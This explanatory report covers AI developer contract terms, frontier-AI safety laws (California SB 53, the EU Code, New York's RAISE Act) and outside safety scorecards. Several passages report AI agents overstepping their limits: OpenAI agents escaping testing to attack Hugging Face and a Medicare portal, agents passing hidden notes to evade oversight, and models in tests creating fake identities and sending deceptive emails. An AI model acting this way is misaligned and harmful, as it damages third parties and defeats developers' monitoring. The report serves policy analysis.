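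The figures also count a small startup's contract the same as one from OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to the biggest developers, whose standard business terms are better than the typical AI vendor's in several ways. For example, 92 percent of the vendors in the sample claim broad rights over customers' data, but Anthropic promises not to train on a business customer's content, and OpenAI promises not to do so unless the customer explicitly agrees.

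### The largest developers' terms

Anthropic and OpenAI publish the contracts that business customers get if they don't negotiate. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the developer promise that the service will work as described? | No, the customer takes it "as is" | Yes, it must match the documentation in all material respects |
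| Does it promise accurate answers? | No | No |
| What is the most it will normally pay? | The fees paid in the previous 12 months | The fees paid in the 12 months before the event |
| When does that limit not apply? | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct |
| Which lawsuits against the customer will it cover? | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims |
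| Must it give notice when a model changes? | The terms contain no such duty | Only if an update materially reduces what the service can do |

OpenAI updated its agreement in December 2025, effective January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an automated monitor of companies' terms. ConductAtlas also reports that the new version keeps the 12-month limit and the customer's right to leave if OpenAI materially reduces the service.

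The clearest difference between the two companies is that OpenAI offers a warranty, which only a minority of AI vendors do. Anthropic promises to comply with all laws that apply to its provision of the services. If it broke SB 53 by misleading the public about catastrophic risk, a customer might argue that it had also broken the contract. The customer would still have to prove that SB 53 is one of those laws and that the breach caused the customer a loss.

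Both developers make the customer responsible for checking outputs. Anthropic also requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. So a hospital that builds its chatbot on Claude must give patients this warning, even if it advertises the chatbot as safe.

Google and Microsoft offer similar protection against intellectual-property claims. Google Cloud covers claims over the data it used to train its models and over the content they generate. In April 2026, its list of covered services included generally available versions of Gemini (Google Cloud, 2026). Only paying customers get the protection for generated content, according to a contract in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Google also limits its liability for paid cloud services to 12 months' fees. Microsoft's most prominent promises concern data. The company commits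 not to share Azure OpenAI customers' prompts with other customers or with OpenAI, and not to use them to improve its models, according to an article that two lawyers wrote for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These indemnities would help a hospital if a publisher sued it because the chatbot had reproduced a copyrighted textbook, but not if a patient sued because the chatbot's advice was dangerous. Developers have good reasons to cover copyright claims. They chose the training data, they can defend many similar lawsuits with the same lawyers, and many customers would not have bought the product otherwise. Developers also chose how to train their models to answer medical questions, but injuries depend much more on what the customer does with the answers.

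The terms on model changes do not ensure that customers learn when an update makes a model less safe. Suppose an update improves a model at most tasks but makes it slightly less likely to treat chest pain as urgent. OpenAI would not have to notify the hospital unless the update materially reduced the service's functionality. If it did send a notice, the hospital would have five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which is very little time to retest a chatbot. Under Anthropic's terms, the hospital could leave at any time but might not know it had a reason to. Customers can reduce this risk by choosing a dated version of a model, where the developer offers one, and testing each new version before switching.

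Disputes with either developer normally go to arbitration, and customers give up the right to take part in a class action, so each hospital has to bring its own case. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may not learn about the failure even if the hospital wins.

### A $10 million failure

Suppose the hospital group pays a developer $500,000 a year. In the third year, the developer updates the model, and for several weeks the chatbot marks too few messages as urgent. Some patients get treatment too late. The group pays them $8 million in settlements and spends $1.5 million on reviewing old messages and contacting patients. It also loses $500,000 in revenue while the chatbot is offline, for a total loss of $10 million.

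The hospital can recover money under its contract only if the developer broke a promise. It would struggle to identify a broken promise under Anthropic's standard terms, because Anthropic makes none about the model's performance. It would have to identify a way the service failed to match its documentation under OpenAI's agreement.

If the hospital succeeds, it must then show that the contract covers its losses. Both companies exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, so the hospital probably can't claim the $500,000 in revenue. The developer would argue that the patients' settlements are indirect too. If an arbitrator agreed, the hospital could claim at most $1.5 million.

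The limit on liability then decides the final amount, whichever way the arbitrator ruled on the settlements:

| Limit on liability | Most the hospital could recover | Share of its $10 million loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve months' fees | $500,000 | 5% |
| Six months' fees | $250,000 | 2.5% |
| Fees paid so far, if the failure comes after three months of monthly payments | $125,000 | 1.25% |

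The first row reflects the standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic's consumer terms let customers recover at most six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so someone paying $20 a month could get no more than $120. The last row reflects both developers' limits for businesses, which depend on what the customer has already paid. A hospital that pays monthly therefore has the least protection just after launch, before it has learned much about how the chatbot behaves.

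OpenAI has a healthcare addendum, dated November 2024, for customers that send it patients' health information. It raises OpenAI's liability limit to $1 million or three times the annual fees, whichever is greater, which would be $1.5 million for this hospital. But the addendum also excludes liability for any advice, diagnosis or treatment that a patient receives, so the higher limit would mostly help if OpenAI mishandled patients' data.

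The addendum also requires the hospital to test the service for accuracy in its own use, and to let only properly licensed people use it for healthcare activities such as practicing medicine. A hospital could therefore breach the addendum by offering a chatbot that advises patients without a clinician. OpenAI also states in its current service terms that it does not intend customers to use its products to diagnose or treat illness. This fits poorly with selling a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare, although OpenAI tells that product's users to verify the information it gives and use their own professional judgment.

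The hospital could have to pay for more than its own losses. OpenAI's agreement requires business customers to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims related to their applications. If the injured patients also sued OpenAI and won $3 million, OpenAI could ask the hospital to pay that amount plus OpenAI's legal fees. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so as written, the hospital could owe OpenAI far more than OpenAI could owe the hospital. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, covering claims related to inputs and to certain misuse of the service.

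The patients have no claim under either kind of promise. OpenAI specifies that its agreement gives no rights to anyone but the two parties. The patients would have to rely on negligence or product liability law, and a contract between two companies can't take that away from them.

### Who insures the rest

In this example the hospital still has to find at least $9.5 million, and it would turn to its insurers. Its malpractice policy might pay if the insurer accepts that the nurses' late response caused the injuries, whatever part the chatbot played. But insurers have become warier of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A hospital that renews its policies without reading them might not discover an exclusion until after an accident.

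Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the startup Armilla began offering cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Some of these policies pay when a system performs worse than it did when the policy began. If a hospital's chatbot fell from 95 percent correct answers to 85 percent, the hospital could claim for the resulting losses. If accuracy stayed at 95 percent, the insurer might owe the hospital nothing when a patient got a wrong answer.

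Insurance can also be evidence of safety, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. A low premium from an insurer that has tested the chatbot is more convincing than the seller's own description. The premium is less informative if the policy has a low limit or excludes injuries to patients. The premium also reflects the insurer's lack of data, since few insurers have years of claims over chatbots.

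### Why developers limit their liability

Developers have reasonable arguments for these terms. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, an article by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both sides of such deals, sets out three. AI outputs are probabilistic, so a system that has been right many times can still be wrong. Results depend heavily on what customers supply and how they use the output. Fees are too small to support unlimited liability, especially for damage that appears long after the sale. The article mostly concerns vendors that use AI to produce code or reports for clients, but the arguments also apply to access to a model.

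The argument from probability is the weakest, because a developer that can't guarantee every answer could still guarantee an error rate. Suppose the developer and customer agree on 1,000 test messages, and the developer warrants that the model will mishandle no more than eight. A model with a true error rate of 3 in 1,000 would exceed this limit by chance less than once in 200 tests. If an update raised the rate to 15 in 1,000, the test would catch it about 96 percent of the time. Mack similarly suggests tying warranties to performance measures, with retraining, credits or the right to end the contract as remedies.

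A better argument for putting the risk on customers is that they control how the product is used. The hospital writes the chatbot's instructions, supplies its guidelines and decides whether a nurse reads each draft. OpenAI can't prevent the hospital from using an outdated triage protocol, and it would be odd if OpenAI had to pay for the consequences. But the hospital doesn't control the model's training or updates, and the standard terms make it bear most of the risk from those too.

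Whether fees are too low to cover customers' losses depends on how many customers a failure affects at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each pay the developer $500,000 a year, or $500 million in total. If a model failure causes one of them a $10 million loss each year, the developer could compensate it in full by raising every hospital's fee by 2 percent. But if a faulty update causes the same loss at 100 hospitals in one month, the developer would owe $1 billion, or two years of fees from all its hospitals. Developers sell the same model to everyone, so a shared failure like this is a real possibility and a good reason to have some limit on liability. It is a much weaker reason to set that limit at one year's fees, since a developer could offer three or five years' fees and still cap its total exposure to a single faulty update.

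### Placing each risk with the party that controls it

Morgan Lewis proposes that each party bear the risks it is best placed to understand and control. The vendor would answer for whether its product meets the agreed specifications and passed proper tests. The customer would answer for its own data and instructions, for later modifications, and for decisions it made without a human check that the contract required. The vendor couldn't escape responsibility simply because it had used AI, but it wouldn't have to insure every decision the customer made.

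In the hospital example, the developer would be responsible for the faulty update and the hospital for its protocols and its nurses' checks. Proving which of them caused the failure would be harder. The hospital could run 1,000 of the affected messages through the old and new versions of the model with the same instructions. If the old version ranked 950 correctly and the new one only 800, the update probably caused the failure. The hospital would need its own records of the messages, because a developer that retains no patient data can't supply them. It would also need access to the old version, so the contract should require the developer to keep that version available for some time after an update.

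Some failures have two causes. If the hospital had agreed that nurses would check every message the chatbot marked as routine, but they checked only half, the hospital should bear part of the loss. The parties could divide the loss according to how many of the errors the missing checks would have caught.

Even under this proposal, the hospital might not recover much money. Morgan Lewis would leave ordinary defects under the contract's general liability limit, with correction as the first remedy, and allow higher limits for specific risks. Its examples are intellectual property infringement, breaches of confidentiality, data protection and regulatory violations, but not injuries to patients. If the hospital agreed to a fair division of responsibility but kept a general limit of 12 months' fees, it would still recover at most $500,000. To recover more for injuries, it would also have to negotiate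 a separate, higher limit for them.

Few customers can do that with a large developer. The article for IAPP, written about two years after ChatGPT's launch, says only the largest customers can negotiate deals, and they typically pay more for better protection. Customers also ask AI suppliers to accept extra terms, such as duties to report any problem that affects a system's reliability or safety, keep logs, and let humans override the system's decisions. The duty to report problems would probably be the most valuable to the hospital group. It would be a small burden for an honest developer, and the hospital could switch off the chatbot before the losses reached $10 million.

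## What companies tell regulators

A customer such as a hospital group can learn only what a developer publishes or agrees by contract to disclose, but a legislature can require developers to publish their safety rules, follow them and report serious failures. California's law has done this since January 2026, the European Union has a comparable system, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers also give governments access to unreleased models, though the terms are mostly not public.

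### How a promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, but the law lets the developer decide what each approach is. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models that only its own staff use.

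A developer might promise in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help build a biological weapon, and to withhold any model that fails until it has added safeguards. Before 2026, breaking this promise would have damaged the developer's reputation and perhaps led to a consumer-protection case. Now California's attorney general can also sue the developer under SB 53. But if the framework had said that the developer "may" delay a model that fails, releasing that model without safeguards would probably comply with the framework.

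A company that promises ten tests and runs nine has broken the law, but one that promises only three and runs them all has complied, so developers' lawyers have a reason to prefer weakly worded commitments. Publication partly counters this, because journalists and business customers can compare frameworks and ask why one company promises less. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies however weak the framework is, although it excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

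A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could drop a test on March 1, release a model on March 10 and announce the change on March 31. The attorney general might argue that the published version still bound the developer on March 10, but the law doesn't settle the point. The law also doesn't require a list of the changes, and Zhu found that developers' own accounts leave many out.

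When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full text for five years.

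About every three months, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. The public can't request these summaries or the reports that employees who manage such risks make to the attorney general. The law protects those employees from retaliation.

### Europe and New York

A company that signs the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice keeps a safety and security framework and gives the AI Office each update. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires developers to post their transparency reports online, whereas the AI Act requires similar disclosures directly to regulators.

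OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in both California and Europe. It is the framework that SB 53 requires in California, but only the public summary of the framework that the AI Office receives in Europe. European officials may therefore know more about OpenAI's rules than California's do, although the public in both places reads the same text. Europe's Code also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, which SB 53 does not count as a catastrophic risk.

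New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature had agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

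New York will still require faster notice of an incident than California, within 72 hours rather than 15 days, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. It will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

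| | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives the safety framework | The public | The AI Office, with a summary for the public | The public |
| Notice of a serious incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
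| Who receives that notice | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | AI Office | Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | AI Office | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |

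For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is less than an hour's revenue. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. A California prosecutor could count several violations, but even 20 maximum penalties would total less than a day's revenue. SB 53 probably influences large companies more through publicity and the risk of a lawsuit than through the fine.

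New York's office can also write detailed rules, which may matter more than its higher penalties. SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to demand that a developer make a vague framework more precise, but New York's office might be able to, depending on how broadly it interprets its authority.

### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The framework defines three tiers for most of these risks. A model in the lowest cyber tier gives about as much help as public sources do, or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human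 help.

In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without giving a tier for any of them. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said companies can choose their own rules but must then follow them.

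OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks, and that it still bases its management of the most serious risks on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under that document and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. By this account, OpenAI uses the newer framework to explain to regulators how its existing practices meet their requirements.

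The allegation is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI defined no tiers for it and so could not assign a model to one. The company also described its approach as "exploratory" and argued that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

It is somewhat stronger on cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. A lawyer could argue that this promises some details but not the tier itself. OpenAI also published a "Critical" rating for Astra's cyber abilities, so a reader could guess that the model belongs in the top tier. A regulator shouldn't have to guess, but leaving out the tier withholds fairly little information.

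The Midas Project's strongest argument concerns loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it "currently" estimates how likely and how severe such harm would be, and SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any catastrophic-risk assessment they make under their frameworks. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control. If so, OpenAI can't offer its results under that framework as the missing summary. Either OpenAI made the assessment and should have summarized it, or it didn't make the assessment it had described.

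OpenAI still has a possible defense. It called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory too, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an alignment section that includes a test that tempts the model to misbehave. On September 9, five days before the allegation became public, OpenAI added a warning to that section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable everywhere. A court might accept the section as a summary of loss-of-control risk under another name. It would be a strange way to comply, though, because a reader who looked up "loss of control" in the framework would not find a result under that name in the card.

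The two sides had a similar argument earlier, in February, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's "High" cyber rating for the model should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

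OpenAI may well have meant what it said in February, but a developer that writes a rule, interprets it and then judges its own model has a great deal of freedom. OpenAI has even more because, like Anthropic, it keeps a voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, beside the one it wrote to meet "baseline legal requirements". Keeping them separate probably encourages ambition, because not every goal becomes a legal duty, but it gives California less power to enforce the document OpenAI calls its foundation.

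### What California has done so far

At the end of September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about incidents involving its models. His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The FTC has opened a separate inquiry.

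Bonta's lawsuit of November 16 concerns the escaped agents. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

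Those older laws suit the state's aims better. SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, but Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to stop testing models in this way. SB 53 also doesn't set a standard for how securely a developer must test a model, so prosecutors would first have to find a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company had broken. No court has yet decided whether the missing risk tiers broke the law.

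The suit also shows how much a regulator depends on the company it is investigating. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Barmann reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to the complaint, the figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI, so it must have provided at least some information that the public didn't have.

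### What governments learn in private

The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

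Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure what a model can do instead of how well it refuses. If a model with safeguards refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, evaluators still don't know whether someone who got past the refusal could obtain the explanation. Experts from across the government can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings. The agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a bad result doesn't automatically stop a release.

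An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave officials 60 days to write a framework under which developers could submit models for review up to 30 days before release. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and others met at the White House to go through a draft, which the administration did not plan to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

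According to leaked details, the framework applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could reduce the risk from unreleased models used inside a company, which release rules usually miss. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on experimental models inside OpenAI.

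The order rules out any licensing requirement. But in June the government had used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market until the company strengthened their security. Other developers may therefore not feel free to skip a voluntary review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations described the rules as "secret, voluntary" and called the decision not to publish them "baffling".

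Some of this secrecy has a serious security justification. A report on how evaluators got a model to plan a cyberattack could help someone repeat it. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid review. Government experts may also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons, which they can't do in public. And companies that submit models voluntarily might stop if officials published every embarrassing result.

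These arguments justify hiding test questions, successful attacks and classified comparisons, but they are much weaker reasons to hide which models qualify, who reviews them, how long a review takes or what happens after a bad result. Publishing those rules would teach an attacker almost nothing. Smaller developers need them to plan a release, and some that publish their models openly don't know whether they may take part. They fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. A hospital group might well prefer them, but without published rules it couldn't find out what the approval meant.

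The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can publish more. In a July test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute named the models and reported the numbers, even though the results also reflected badly on its own precautions. It had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, not separate incidents.

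SB 53's rule on redactions would be a reasonable compromise for the federal government. The White House could publish the framework with the sensitive parts removed and describe what kind of information it had removed and why. Similarly, CAISI could disclose the model it evaluated, the general risks it tested for, and whether the developer made changes before release. The public still couldn't check the results, but it would at least know which models had been tested and for what risks.

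### Notice after something goes wrong

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

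SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report the breach even to California. The law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
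- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If the effects on Australians were minor, only the provision on deception could apply, and whether it does depends on what the agent did to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The same is largely true of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers have traced it to early May, when agents struggling with their assigned security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the notes to share partial attacks and divide up work, Nolan reported. One could call this evading oversight, but it is less clear that the agents deceived anyone. A lawyer could argue either side, and that ambiguity is a flaw in a rule that someone has to apply within 15 days.

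The EU Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. This order seems sensible, because stopping an ongoing attack is more urgent than investigating past harm. New York's 72-hour limit will also be much shorter than California's. But New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, so a breach like the one in Australia may fall outside its law too.

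California's 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring that notices a breach after 80 days can report it on day 95 and still comply. A short deadline is therefore of limited use unless the law also requires adequate monitoring. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they identify incidents, but doesn't specify how quickly they should find them.

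California accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, so a company in Hugging Face's position could report an attack itself. This helps when the victim notices the intrusion and recognizes that an AI agent was responsible, which Australia's government evidently did not do for about three months.

OpenAI has since disclosed more cases of its agents misbehaving, bringing the published total to 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control is over four times as high. The two counts may use different definitions, and many of the 80 may have ended harmlessly inside OpenAI's systems, but outsiders can't check this while the company withholds the details. OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls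 and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company. The critics reply that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary.

Anthropic confirmed that its models had broken into other organizations' systems three times. Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems and made unauthorized changes during a test. Irregular, the contractor involved, said that a misconfiguration had given the model internet access and that the model hadn't escaped from a closed environment. Four nonprofit groups have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists further cases, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. No court has ruled on their claims.

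California's first summary of critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymous, combined information, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It could show how often developers report such incidents, but not which developers report them. A low number would be hard to interpret because it could mean that few incidents happened, that developers missed some, or that some fell outside the definition.

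SB 53 also doesn't require a developer whose agent enters another organization's systems to notify that organization. If an agent broke into the hospital group's records, the hospital would need to know within hours so that it could close the security gap and check whether anyone had altered a patient's file.

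## How outsiders score companies from public documents

Few hospitals have the staff to compare a dozen safety frameworks line by line. Researchers at universities and nonprofits make these comparisons and publish the results as scores or grades. They work mostly from documents the companies wrote, so a score depends on what a company chose to publish as well as on what it did.

### From a promise to a number

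One of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 was to prioritize research on the risks AI poses to society. The commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", but doesn't say how much of any of these would be enough. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split this commitment into four yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company scores 1 on an indicator if its own public documents show that the answer is yes, and 0 if they don't.

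The researchers also had to decide what counted as evidence. A trust and safety team deals with abuse of a company's products. To get the point for empowering one, a company's documents had to identify the team and suggest that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. OpenAI's results for this commitment were:

| Indicator | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empowers trust and safety teams | 0 | OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team |
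| Advances AI safety research | 1 | It had developed its Preparedness Framework |
| Advances privacy | 1 | It had explained how it limits personal information in training and in answers |
| Protects children | 1 | It worked with two child-protection organizations |

OpenAI therefore got 3 of 4 points for this commitment. Across all eight commitments, it met 25 of 30 indicators, for a score of 83 percent.

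Two of the researchers each scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the other 117 in discussion with their coauthors, so the average company had about seven disputed scores out of 30. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft scored 25, 24, 23 and 22 points. Their order could have changed if the group had settled two or three disputes differently.

The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. Each counts equally, so the seven indicators for public reporting affect the total much more than the two for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. If each commitment counted equally instead, Microsoft would overtake Google, 74 percent to 72.

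### What the White House signatories had documented

Wang and colleagues reported that the 16 signatories averaged 52 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it signed a year after the first group. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. That average counts Palantir as a zero. Palantir sells software built on AI but, as far as the researchers knew, did not develop frontier models. The paper also reports an average of 23 percent, which gives Palantir full marks because the commitment hardly applies to it.

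A similar choice inflates the best result, an average of 92 percent for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated images and audio. Eight of the 16 companies got full marks automatically because their main models produced neither. The other eight averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeated that companies did best on watermarking and worst on weight security, but that sentence doesn't mention the automatic marks. Four of Anthropic's 24 points were automatic. Without them, Anthropic would have 20 out of 26 points, or 77 percent, the same as Google.

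The researchers stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024, so the scores describe companies as they were a year before SB 53 took effect. The main scorecards published since then use different questions, so they don't show whether these scores have improved.

### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgment instead of a checklist. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other technologies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

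| Company | Overall grade | Average score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
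| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other three domains are risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability. Reviewers gave one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

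This lets reviewers consider things that a checklist would miss. For example, a checklist might record only whether OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and makes recommendations. The panel could also consider that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group, a power the institute wants them to give up. The panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks although neither had published one. The institute says that Chinese regulation largely explains those companies' ratings.

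The disadvantage is that outsiders can't trace how a grade was reached. Wang and colleagues published every score with a reason, so a company can dispute a single point. The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a C could mean that all the reviewers thought a company was mediocre, or that half admired it and half thought it was reckless.

Letter grades also make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+. Anthropic missed a B- by a similarly small margin.

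### Scoring promises and scoring openness

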